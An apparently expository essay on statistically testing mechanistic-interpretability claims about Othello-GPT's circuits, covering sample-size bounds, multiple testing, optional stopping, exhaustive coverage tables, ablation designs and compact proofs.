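If a claim has failed in some games, a researcher can use an exact binomial interval instead. For the A4 rule, which gets the colours of B4 and C4 right in 37 of 44 games, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 93%.

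### Twenty games or a thousand moves

Someone defending the check of head 0.2 could object that each game tests the head many times. A 60-move game contains 58 tests, so 20 games give 1,160 observations. If these were independent, they would lower the bound from 13.9% to 0.26%.

The 1,160 observations aren't independent, because moves in one game share most of their history. If an unusual opening disturbs head 0.2's attention weights at move index 20, it may well disturb them at 21 and 22 too. The observations are therefore equivalent to more than 20 but fewer than 1,160 independent ones, and nobody has measured how many.

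Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had the same problem in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They compared published language-model circuits with the full models on a million pairs, made by combining each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs. Many pairs shared an input, so for their statistical bounds they counted the million pairs as 1,000 samples, accepting that this understated their evidence.

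The equivalent for Othello-GPT is to count each game once and pass it only if the pattern holds at every move. The bound of 13.9% then applies to the share of games with any failure, and the average share of moves that fail can't be higher than that. Drawing one random move from each of several thousand games would give a more precise estimate for moves.

### A rule fitted to the games that confirm it

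The bounds also hold only if the researcher fixed the claim before looking at the games. But the researcher revised the A4 rule using the same 50 games, so the 6.6% figure for L1N421 is too optimistic.

A rule that fails in 10% of games has only a 0.5% chance of passing a test on 50 games. But someone who tries 100 such rules, each failing independently of the others, has a 40% chance of finding at least one that passes.

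Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, raise this worry about interpretability in general. They point out that many findings rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgement, so researchers may be cherry-picking or fitting their interpretations to particular inputs. They would like statisticians to develop methods for testing many hypotheses at once, which researchers could use when screening thousands of neurons.

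The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of rules tried. With 100 rules and 50 games, this raises the bound from 5.8% to 14.1%. But it works only if the researcher has counted the rules, and a researcher exploring by hand doesn't count every idea dropped after a glance at a plot.

Testing the rule on new games is a better remedy. If it fails on them and the researcher revises it again, the new version should be tested on another set of new games.

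Reuse is less of a problem for L0N377. The researcher found this neuron by comparing games 0 and 11, without using the other 48 games, but did use those 48 to help settle the description of when it fires.

### Plots that look similar

The researcher applied a numerical pass mark to the move detectors only in game 0. In other games the researcher judged the plots by eye, as with the attention patterns, which "look qualitatively similar". A reader can't tell how weak a spike would have had to be to count as a failure.

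Missed failures weaken the bound. If the researcher notices only half of them, the probability of an apparently clean run is (1 − q/2)^n, and every bound doubles. Twenty apparently clean games then could not rule out a failure rate of 28%.

A program could apply the mark from game 0 to every other game. For head 0.2, the mark could be that it contributes more strongly than any other head against "blank" for the cell filled one move earlier. If some patterns still need a human judge, a colleague could mix in plots from the wrong neuron or head. The share of these plots that the researcher rejects would show how well the check by eye works.

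A pass mark treats a near miss and a complete breakdown alike. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by bounding a percentile. They measure how far the circuit's output probabilities diverge from the full model's on each input, then look for a value that the divergence stays below on most inputs.

With 59 random inputs, the largest divergence observed is an upper bound on the 95th percentile, at 95% confidence. The bound fails only if all 59 divergences fall below the 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%, by the same formula as for a clean run. The bound can be loose, because the largest of 59 values may be far above the true 95th percentile.

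A tight bound on the 99th percentile requires 1,049 inputs. The researcher uses the sixth-largest divergence as the bound, so a single extreme input can't determine the result. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the worst inputs for published circuits and found that the extremes can be far from the average.

### Stating what the average is an average of

Faithfulness scores are averages, so they need a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a procedure for adding one. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. For head 0.2, the inputs could be random legal games with a randomly chosen move in each. The intervention could replace the head's output with its output at the same move index in another random game.

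The choice of interventions can greatly change the measured agreement. One of Asiaee's experiments compared a small network that reads handwritten digits with reduced versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped some units' values for their values on another image, made the matching swaps in the reduced version, and checked whether the two gave the same answer. The best reduced version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

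Once the researcher has fixed both distributions, the number of tests follows from a standard inequality. For any score between 0 and 1, a margin of ε at confidence 1 − δ needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, which rounds up to 738 tests. At the same δ, the margin is about 19 percentage points for 50 games and 30 points for 20. An average score of 0.8 over 20 games would therefore be weak evidence, since the true average could be as low as about 0.5.

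The formula is cautious because it assumes that scores might vary as much as possible. It is still useful for planning, since it needs no information about the results.

An explanation can be wrong even when the margin is narrow. Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by restoring groups of attention heads and measuring how much of the correct behaviour returned. A group of 13 heads recovered 97.2% and a group of three recovered 96.4%. Both passed a 90% mark after about 100 tests, although naming only the three heads would give a much less complete account. As Asiaee acknowledges, the method certifies the score but not whether the score captures the mechanism.

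### Stopping when the results look good

The researcher doesn't explain why the check of head 0.2 ended after 20 games. People often stop when they feel convinced, and the formula for 738 tests doesn't account for that.

Suppose a pattern holds in only 80% of games, and a researcher hopes to see it in at least 90% of a sample. If the researcher fixes the sample at 20 games in advance, at least 18 will fit by luck 21% of the time. If the researcher also checks after 10 games and stops if at least nine fit, the chance of reaching 90% rises to 41%.

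Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that holds at every sample size at once, so the researcher can check the results after each test and stop at any time. The more efficient of Asiaee's two versions uses an imaginary gambler. To test whether the failure rate could be 5%, the gambler starts with one coin and bets that each game will pass, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 5%. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one coin into 20, so if that happens, the researcher can rule out a failure rate of 5%.

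Asiaee caps the size of the bets. At the cap, each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.025 and each failure by 0.525, so 122 passes in a row bring it to 20. Asiaee reports 125 for a perfect match because the gambler bets nothing at first and builds up to the cap. A cruder confidence sequence, based on the same inequality as the 738 tests, needs 4,172 passes.

The clean-run formula corresponds to a gambler who stakes everything on every game. The money grows faster, so 59 passes are enough, but a single failure loses it all. With this formula too, a researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like, as long as they accept that one failure ends the claim. The formula no longer applies if they explain a failure away, or amend the rule and continue the count.

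### Hunting for failures without biasing the score

A researcher who finds a failure usually wants to look at similar cases. Those cases then make up too much of the sample, and the average no longer describes ordinary games. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used to choose the tests.

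Suppose B4 is blank in 10% of games when a player fills A4, and the circuit fails in a fifth of those games and in no others. Its true failure rate is 2%. If a researcher draws half the sample at random and half only from games with a blank B4, then games with a blank B4 make up 55% of the sample, and the unweighted failure rate is 11%. Weighting each of those games by 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, brings the estimate back to 2%. Asiaee's proofs cover the choice of interventions, but the same weighting works for games.

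Searching for failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that an explanation's score was below 70%, while a method that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To certify a different explanation above 90%, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and the other method needed 3,800. With only five runs of each, the first difference could be due to chance. The better reason to search for failures is to collect examples that someone can study, as the researcher did with the 13 games that broke the simple A4 rule.

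### What fixed weights add

People who trace circuits by hand can reasonably object that these bounds ignore Othello-GPT's internals and assume it might do anything in the next game, even though its weights are the same in every game. If a researcher understands how those weights produce a result, a few games should count for more than the same number of blind trials.

The reply is strongest for L0N1442, the move detector for B3. Almost all of this neuron's input comes from the B3 token, and that part is the same in every game, apart from a rescaling step. The detector would fail only if the attention heads sent it a far larger signal than usual. Researchers can also compute the token's part of the input for all 60 tokens from the weights, without sampling any games.

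The reply amounts to assigning some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between "this never fails" and "this fails at some rate between 0 and 100%", with all rates in that range equally likely. After 20 clean games, the probability that it never fails is about 95%. But if the alternative is limited to rates between 0 and 5%, again equally likely, 20 clean games raise that probability from 50% to only 61%, and 50 games raise it to 73%. A few clean games are therefore good evidence against a coincidence but poor evidence against rare exceptions, even for someone who finds the mechanism plausible.

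The reply also holds only if the account of the mechanism is correct. The network applies the same function to every game because its weights are fixed, but the researcher may have described that function incorrectly. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the author reports forming a theory of how Othello-GPT's MLP layers compute which discs flip, and then disproving it.

The account also has to cover everything that changes from game to game. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence about what an intervention would have done on one input doesn't extend to other inputs without a structural model, which describes what depends on what. The researcher has such a model for L0N1442 but only part of one for L1N421, whose input from the layer-0 attention heads remains unexplained.

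A component that works the same way on every input can still matter more on some inputs than on others. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that they varied widely between prompts. In Othello-GPT, other components override L1N421 in the seven games where it misfires.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide some evidence that a mechanism can carry over to new inputs, since their circuits for copying rare and common words were largely interchangeable. Their test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own words only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also didn't test whether the mechanism differed between positions in the sequence, which limits how far their result supports the Othello claims, since those are supposed to hold at every move index.

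The move index could well matter for the A4 rule. L0N377 gets information about whether B4 is filled from heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, whose attention the researcher describes as fairly constant. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the move that filled B4 gets a sixth of it at move index 5 and only 1/58 at move index 57. The signal that suppresses L0N377 might therefore become too weak late in the game, and L1N421 would then fail to fire when it should.

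In game 39, a player fills A4 at move index 57 and L1N421 fires as the rule requires, so the signal can last that long. A few hundred games in which a player fills A4 in the last ten moves would show whether it usually does, and would test the rule much more strictly than the same number of random games.

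## Covering every cell, move index and exception

Random games rarely include a player filling A4 in the last ten moves, and many other unusual cases are just as rare. Drawing more random games mostly repeats the common cases. A researcher can instead list every case the general claim covers, work out which ones need games, and collect enough games for those that do. This is manageable for blank cells, because the claim covers 60 cells and 59 move indices.

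A test of the whole account, including cells filled three or more moves earlier, could start with the weights, then use held-out games and end with ablations. The predictions in this proposed design come from the 2024 account and the pass marks are suggestions, so neither is a result.

### What the weights can settle without any games

The stream entering layer 0 depends only on the current move and its place in the sequence, so it can take only 60 × 59 = 3,540 values, and a program can go through all of them.

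A systematic test could begin with the move detectors. Multiplying each of the 3,540 streams by a detector's input weights gives the part of the detector's input that doesn't come from attention, or 212,400 numbers for 60 detectors. If the account is right, L0N1442 receives a high input from B3 at all 59 positions and a low one from every other move. A single game can show B3 at only one position. Running the same calculation on all 2,048 neurons would test whether each cell has exactly one detector, including any cell that game 0 leaves out.

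Attention also adds to a detector's input, but the program can calculate, without running a game, bounds on how much it adds. A head's output is a weighted average of the values it would write for each move alone, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

For example, suppose B3 gives L0N1442 an input of 4, no other move gives it more than 0.5, and each of the eight heads can add anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The neuron then receives at least 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 when a player fills B3 and at most 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 at any other time. If its firing threshold is between 2.1 and 2.4, it is a perfect detector in every possible game. (The rescaling step between the heads and the neurons would need its own bound.) If each head could add or subtract 0.3, the two ranges would overlap, and the calculation would not show that the detector is perfect. The neuron might still work in every legal game,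 because the eight heads may never reach their extremes together.

The program can also tabulate what the heads write. With 8 heads, 60 moves and 60 cells, there are 28,800 entries for each position, or about 1.7 million in all. The move and the cell match in 480 of the 28,800, and in those entries the head should write strongly against "blank". The other 28,320 should be close to zero, since a move at B3 shouldn't cause a head to mark C3 as filled.

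Nanda and colleagues reported an average similarity of −0.862, but this covers only 60 of the 480 matching entries because they used the best head for each cell. The average could also hide a cell for which no head works well.

### Why attention weights need games

How much attention a head pays to each earlier move is harder to tabulate. The weight that position t gives to position k is

A(t, k) = exp(a(t, k)) / Σⱼ exp(a(t, j)), for j = 0 to t,

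where a(t, k) is a score that the head computes from the two positions. In layer 0, this score depends only on the moves at t and k and on where they come in the sequence. That leaves about 6 million possible scores per head, which a program can compute in full. But the sum in the denominator runs over every move so far, so the weight depends on the whole game, and there are far too many games to list.

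A worst-case calculation still gives a lower bound on attention. Suppose head 0.2 always scores the previous move at least 5 higher than any other. At move index 30, the head can attend to 30 other moves, so the previous move gets at least e⁵ / (e⁵ + 30), or 83%, of its attention. At move index 58, the minimum is 72%. With a margin of 3, these minimums drop to 40% and 26%.

A low minimum wouldn't refute the account, since the worst combination of moves may never occur in a legal game. But the researcher could use it to decide which games to generate, namely those with the moves that compete most strongly for the head's attention.

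### A minimum count for every entry

To test the actual weights, the researcher needs games and a way to see which cases they cover. A table can show this, with a row for each cell and a column for each number of moves since a player filled it, from 0 to 58. The entry in row B3 and column 12 lists the position from each game twelve moves after a player fills B3.

Each game contributes at most one case to this entry, because a player fills B3 only once. The cases in an entry therefore all come from different games, which avoids counting 1,160 related observations from 20 games as if they were independent.

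This table isn't enough by itself, because a network that marked all 60 cells as filled from the start would pass all 1,770 cases in a 60-move game. The same game also contains 1,770 cases in which a cell is still blank, and these need a second table, arranged by cell and move index.

Some entries must stay empty. For example, Black has only four legal first moves, so only those four cells can have been filled for 58 moves. Other empty entries may be impossible or just rare, so the researcher should report them as untested unless the rules exclude them.

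By the clean-run formula, 299 games without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate in a single entry. The two tables together have up to 7,080 entries. Each entry needs at least 1,181 games, only about four times as many, to keep the risk of any false assurance across all of them to 5%.

Li and colleagues set aside 3,796,010 random games for validation, which would be enough to test any entry that appears in at least one game in 3,200. For rarer entries, a program can generate games that lead to the required position. Running the network on all 3.8 million games would take roughly 10¹⁶ operations, or minutes on a modern graphics processor. The researcher would also have to keep the test games separate from those used to train the probes.

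### Games with a pass

Testing more games doesn't help distinguish two descriptions of a circuit that agree in nearly all of them. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes heads 0.0 and 0.7 as attending to every other move, starting one move back, and also as attending to the other player's moves. These descriptions agree as long as the players alternate.

When a player has to pass, the number of steps back to a move no longer determines who made it. Othello-GPT has no token for a pass, so passes don't appear in the sequence. Suppose Black moves at index 40, White has no legal move, and Black moves again at index 41. The move at index 40 is one step back from index 41, but Black made both.

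In layer 0, the attention formula is enough to choose between two descriptions of a head, "every other move" and "the other player's moves". The ratio between the weights for two earlier moves, k and j, is exp(a(t, k) − a(t, j)). It depends only on the moves at t, k and j and their positions, which a pass doesn't change. A layer-0 head therefore can't switch from odd to even steps after a pass, so "the other player's moves" must fail after the first pass, though "every other move" may be accurate. If a test appeared to show otherwise, the most likely explanation would be a bug.

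A pass shouldn't affect the explanation of blank cells, provided the heads for odd and even steps together still attend to every earlier move. Passes matter more for colours. If a player fills A4 and the opponent has to pass, the same player moves again, so the discs just captured below A4 are "mine", but the A4 rule marks them as "theirs".

This exception is easy to miss. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" and "yours" by odd and even steps in the sequence, which matches the player about to move only until the first pass. With those labels, the A4 rule would appear correct here, so a test has to replay each game under the rules to find out whose turn it is.

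### Removing heads and keeping heads

The tables would show whether the network represents blank cells correctly and whether the named heads make the expected contributions. Testing whether the network depends on those heads requires ablations. The researcher first needs to establish which heads the account means, because the 2024 note gives head 0.6 in one place and head 0.5 in another.

Nanda and colleagues provide an independent check. They put layer-0 heads 4 and 7 in one group and heads 1, 3 and 8 in another, according to whose moves the heads attend to. A layer has only eight heads, so their numbering must start at 1. Numbered from 0, the groups are heads 0.3 and 0.6, and heads 0.0, 0.2 and 0.7. These match the groups in the body of the 2024 note, so head 0.5 in its summary is almost certainly a mistake.

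The choice of replacement activations also matters. If the researcher replaces head 0.2's output with its output from another game, the new output will encode the cell filled one move earlier in that other game, so the swap adds false information as well as removing true information. Averaging the head's output over many games at the same move index mostly avoids adding false information. The swap is still useful as a further test because it checks a more specific prediction, that the network should start treating a particular wrong cell as filled.

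The 2024 account then makes the following predictions.

| Ablated in layer 0 | Filled cells that should now read as blank |
|---|---|
| Head 0.2 | The cell filled one move earlier |
| Head 0.3 | The cell filled two moves earlier |
| Heads 0.0 and 0.7 | Cells filled 3, 5, 7 and so on moves earlier |
| Head 0.6 | Cells filled 4, 6, 8 and so on moves earlier |
| Heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | None |
| All five named heads | Every cell except the one just filled |
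| One cell's move detector | That cell, but only on the move that fills it |

Heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 are the controls. In the account of the A4 rule, they pass information about B4 to L0N377, so ablating them could change the colours of some cells, but it should not affect blank cells. Ablating all three together also tests whether the five named heads are enough.

The claim that the network uses only the five named heads is stronger, and ablating all five tests it directly. If the network still represents which cells players filled earlier, it gets that information some other way. It may well do so, since all eight heads can carry the information. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 also attend one move back, so they may partly compensate for the loss of head 0.2. If ablating head 0.2 changes little, the next step is to ablate all three together.

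The researcher should apply the blank-cell probes immediately after layer 0 and again after later layers. The 56 heads in layers 1 to 7 can also attend to earlier positions, where the move may still be identifiable from the stream, so the network could recover in layer 1 what it lost in layer 0. That would refute the claim of exclusive use for the network as a whole, even if the account of layer 0 were accurate.

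The last measurement is of the predicted moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divide illegal Othello moves into those on occupied cells, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal on the opponent's turn. An error about blank cells should mainly raise the probability of moves on occupied cells, so that probability is a better measure here than the total number of illegal moves. Moves legal only for the opponent would show whether the network had missed a pass.

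An ablated network has to be compared with the intact network at the same move index. Cao and colleagues found that the intact network's total probability of illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at the last move it predicts. Without that baseline, a researcher could blame the ablation for errors that the network makes anyway.

From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues increasingly often found that the network's predicted moves were correct at an earlier layer than the board read by the probe. They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough when few cells are left. Yet editing the board representation after move 30 still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network may therefore use both the board representation and simpler circuits late in the game, and an ablation that ruins the board representation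 might damage late moves less than early ones.

### Pass marks and the worst entry

The researcher should fix the pass marks before seeing any results. For the weights, a pass could require each move to give its own detector a higher input than any other move does, at all 59 positions. For the two tables, it could require the probe after layer 0 to be right in at least 99% of cases in every entry. It could also require that ablating a named head makes at least 90% of its target cells read as blank and changes no more than 1% of the other readings in any entry. The controls would also have to stay below that 1%.

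Other thresholds would be reasonable, but each entry must meet the threshold, not only the average. Nanda and colleagues' results illustrate why. On 1,000 games, their probe distinguished blank from filled cells with 76.8% accuracy before the layer-0 heads and 98.9% after them, but before the layer-0 neurons. An error rate of 1.1% over 60 cells and 59 positions is about 39 errors per game. A game has 59 cases in which a player has just filled the cell, so the probe could be wrong in two thirds of these and right everywhere else. If the account is right, we would expect errors in these cases because the move detectors haven't acted yet.

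With thousands of entries, at least one will show a high failure rate by chance, so the worst entries need to be tested again on new games. If every entry had a true failure rate of 0.5%, the average entry would show about six failures in 1,181 games, but at least one of the 7,080 entries would probably show 16 or more (about 1.4%).

A failure in one part of the table doesn't necessarily invalidate the whole account. If the heads worked for cells filled up to 40 moves earlier and failed beyond that, the researcher could restrict the claim to those cells. An average over the whole table would show only that the account was slightly worse than expected.

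### Circuits that differ by position

Automated circuit searches have the same problem with averages, because many add up a connection's importance over all positions, which can hide or exaggerate it. If a connection has an effect of +5 at one position and −5 at another, its total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of 20 positions gets a higher total than a connection with an effect of 15 at the only position where it matters.

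Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both cancellation and exaggeration on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They compared a ranking of connections that was open to cancellation with one that wasn't, and 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed. When they kept the method the same and changed only the data, 3.9% differed. For exaggeration, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

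Their method scores each connection separately at each position, along with the links by which a head at one position reads from another. It estimates the effect of each ablation from the gradient, which indicates how the output would respond to a small change, to avoid a separate run for every ablation. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model must give a later year, the resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

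This works easily when every prompt has the same layout. When layouts differ, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled parts such as "subject" and "start year" and treats each part as a single position. A language model can write the schema. When it was also shown which words most influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on schemas written by people.

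The move at index 29 is B3 in one Othello game and H6 in another, so aligning games by move index doesn't align moves that play the same role. A schema would have to label moves by their role, such as "the move that fills B4" and "the move that fills A4". The method requires the labelled parts to come in the same order in every example, so games where B4 is filled before A4 would need a different schema from games where A4 is filled first. Whoever writes the schemas would need to know that this order matters, and an automated search might not have discovered that without the 2024 researcher's comparison of games 0 and 11.

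Position-aware search could reveal that head 0.2 matters one move after B3, or that a language model recalls the first and eighth items in a list differently. But it still averages over examples, so it could not reveal that the circuit fails in one game in a hundred.

### Proofs about every input

The strictest kind of coverage is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. It is feasible to test a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, but they aimed to use an account of how the network operates to guarantee its accuracy over all of them with much less work.

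Each network has one attention head and no neurons. Inspection suggested that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Wherever this account leaves something unexplained, the proof assumes the worst case. A good account leaves little unexplained, so the guaranteed accuracy stays close to the true accuracy.

One of the proofs uses the fact that a head's output is an average, as in the calculation for L0N1442. To cover the input 5, 9, 40, 12, it keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 12, and checks inputs that contain only one other number, either 5 or 9. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the input that contains both. The proof therefore checks every combination of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs rely on more of the account and combine only two numbers at a time.

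| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method takes about 4 million times less compute than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less compute than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Proofs of a given length tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations on accuracy and simplicity together.

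In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had given different explanations of this kind of network, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that built on both. A proof based on this third explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave no accuracy guarantee for any network.

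The new proof also failed for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many lacked the structure their account required. A spot check of a few networks could have missed this, since all 100 came from the same training procedure. Similarly, even a complete test of Othello-GPT would cover only one set of trained weights. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks with the same numbers of layers and heads on Othello and on variants of the game, so a researcher could check whether they contain the same circuit.

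Wu and colleagues also repeated earlier intervention tests on a network that they knew did not fit the older explanation, and the results still supported it. They conclude that failing an intervention test can be strong evidence against an explanation, while passing one is weaker evidence for it. By contrast, a proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation is right, but a useless guarantee may only mean that someone translated the explanation into a proof too cautiously.

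These proofs concern how often the network gives the right answer, but a proof can also concern whether a circuit agrees with the full network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) joined a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image. They then used a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every small change to the image.

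In tests on four small image networks, circuits that an ordinary search had checked only on sampled images passed in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. Circuits built with the verifier passed in every case and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, rather than less than a second.

Othello moves can't change by a small amount, so that guarantee has no direct counterpart here. A second guarantee by Hadad and colleagues is more relevant, because it covers every replacement activation that a range of inputs could produce. Circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases. For the blank-cell circuit, such a proof would remove the need to choose between averages and activations from other games.

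Size is the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors add up quickly when a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, they approximated several of the head's matrices separately. Each error was small, but the combined worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their network had one layer and one head, far smaller than Othello-GPT. A proof about the move detectors in layer 0 looks feasible, since their inputs come from 3,540 known streams and eight averages. L1N421 reads the combined output of everything in layer 0 and the heads of layer 1, so a large set of held-out games is a more realistic test of the A4 rule.

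## Othello-GPT hypotheses tested on thousands of games

No published work tests the A4 rule on a large set of held-out games, but researchers have tested other claims about Othello-GPT on thousands of them. Most of those claims also began with a pattern noticed in a few neurons or a few moves, so their test results give some indication of how reliable spot checks are.

### Earlier evidence on blank cells

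Nanda and colleagues studied blank cells a year before the 2024 notes, and their evidence is in some ways broader. Their calculation from the weights covers all 60 playable cells. They also compared partial games with and without a move at A4, which covers only that cell but shows what the attention heads do in actual play. Different heads changed their output depending on which player had filled A4, as one would expect if each head follows one player's moves.

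The 2024 account is more specific because it assigns different heads to cells filled one move earlier, two moves earlier and so on. Nanda and colleagues didn't report their results by how long ago a player had filled A4, so the results neither confirm nor refute this assignment of heads.

They did show that the network depends on the "blank" directions. They took positions from many games, pushed the residual stream towards "blank" for a cell that a player had already filled, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board without that disc. Without any edit, the predictions averaged 2.73 errors. An older, more complicated method reduced this to 0.11, and the edit worked about as well.

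Nanda and colleagues' edit changed the predictions only when they applied it to enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still read the original information from the residual stream, or that the network may compensate for the edit. Either would complicate a test of the blank-cell circuit, since removing head 0.2's output in layer 0 might not stop the network from tracking a cell.

### Neurons that recognise a legal move

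The team that published the two hand-traced circuits also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. They started from one game in which Nanda had noticed that the layer 5 neurons strongly affected three neighbouring cells.

The team defined a "board pattern" as any line of discs that makes a particular move legal, and counted 1,036 of them. For example, G1 is a legal move if it is blank, F1 is "yours" and E1 is "mine".

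The team treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector that is on when its activation passes a threshold. It then scored the neurons on 60,000 board positions, about as many as 1,000 games contain. The score, called F1, combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of positions where one of a neuron's patterns is present when the neuron is on. Recall is the share of positions where the neuron is on when one of its patterns is present. The team found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that meet this threshold and each respond to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the team lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9 and removed the restriction on which neurons counted.

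The real coverage may be higher still. The total of 1,036 such lines on an 8 × 8 board includes 76 that would make a central cell legal, but nobody can play there because those cells are never blank. If the team's percentages are out of 1,036, then 75.2% is 779 patterns, or 81% of the remaining 960, and the looser figure becomes almost 98%.

This is strong evidence that the detectors exist. Even the best of the network's 16,384 neurons would be very unlikely to match a common pattern this well by chance. The evidence about what the detectors do is weaker. When the team ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, the probability of the matching move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probability of other moves changed by 0.03%. The effect is specific to the matching move but small, perhaps because several neurons recognise the same pattern.

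In layer 7, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. These neurons fire when their move is legal and then lower its probability. The team guesses that they even out the probabilities of legal moves, because every legal move is equally likely in the random training games. A plot of when a neuron fires would look the same whether the neuron promotes a move or suppresses it.

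### A theory of flipped discs that failed

In 2025, a student who had written a bachelor's thesis on Othello-GPT published and tested two hypotheses about how the network works out disc colours. The first concerned flipped discs. Nanda and colleagues had already found a direction in the residual stream for "this cell has just flipped", with an F1 of about 0.97 at the best layer. Subtracting this direction for a disc that had just flipped made the network predict moves much as if the flip hadn't happened, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

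The student thought that individual neurons compute which discs flip, each using a rule that specifies an anchor disc that is already "yours", a direction, and the number of "mine" discs to flip before reaching the anchor. For example, a player who fills F5 when C2 is theirs flips E4 and D3 if both belong to the other player. The board allows 1,036 such rules, because they describe the same lines of discs as the board patterns.

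The student had seen many neurons whose weights fitted a rule. One of them, L1N1411, seemed to respond when a player fills F5, G6 or H7 and flips everything between there and C2. In two example positions where a disc flipped, a single neuron with the expected weights accounted for the change, and an ablation confirmed this in one of them. The student then compared every neuron's activation with every rule over 10,000 games and found that many rules had at least one matching neuron.

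To test the theory as a whole, the student wrote a program that worked as follows:

1. At each move, find every rule that applies.
2. Keep the neurons that match those rules, and replace the output of all the others with its average.
3. Look at the cells whose "flipped" reading changed from one layer to the next in the intact network.
4. Count how often the ablated network gives the same reading for those cells.

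In the baseline network, averages replaced all the neurons, so any remaining changes had to come from the attention heads or the averages themselves. If the theory were right, keeping the neurons that matched a rule should have done much better than this baseline. It did no better, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the layer stayed intact.

The clean-run formula makes this less surprising, since two successful examples are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. The comparison over 10,000 games didn't help much, because it measured whether a neuron was more active when a rule applied, not whether the neuron was enough to flip the disc. The threshold for a match was also lenient. A neuron matched a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule held, so even a neuron that was active most of the time could pass.

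The student considered the result "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, because the test covered only a very specific set of rules and the code might contain a bug. The student had checked the program thoroughly only on the L1N1411 example, where it worked.

The test may also have been too strict for a network that adds up many imperfect rules. Such a network needs neurons that push both for and against a flip. For example, L0N377 contributes to the A4 rule by suppressing L1N421. The student's program kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied, and replaced any other neurons that correct or restrain them.

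The failure is little evidence against the A4 rule. That rule depends on whether B4 and C4 are blank, ignores which player owns them, and marks three cells at once, so it isn't one of the rules the student tested. But the failure is a reason to doubt the larger conjecture in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* that many such rules build the whole board, since it shows that a few clean neurons can easily suggest a general scheme that doesn't work.

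In hindsight, before building the large experiment, the student would have picked some rules at random and checked whether their matching neurons implemented them in a few positions. This would still have been a spot check, but a better one, because the rules would not have come from neurons that already looked right.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

The student's second hypothesis did better. It builds on the split between heads that follow one player's moves and heads that follow the other's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that both kinds appear even in a single-layer network.

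The student proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions. A head that attends an even number of moves back gets the board from the same player's side and can copy the label "mine" unchanged, while a head that attends an odd number of moves back has to swap "mine" and "yours". The colour that reaches the current position is then a weighted average of these earlier readings, in which recent moves count for more and a move on which the disc flipped counts most.

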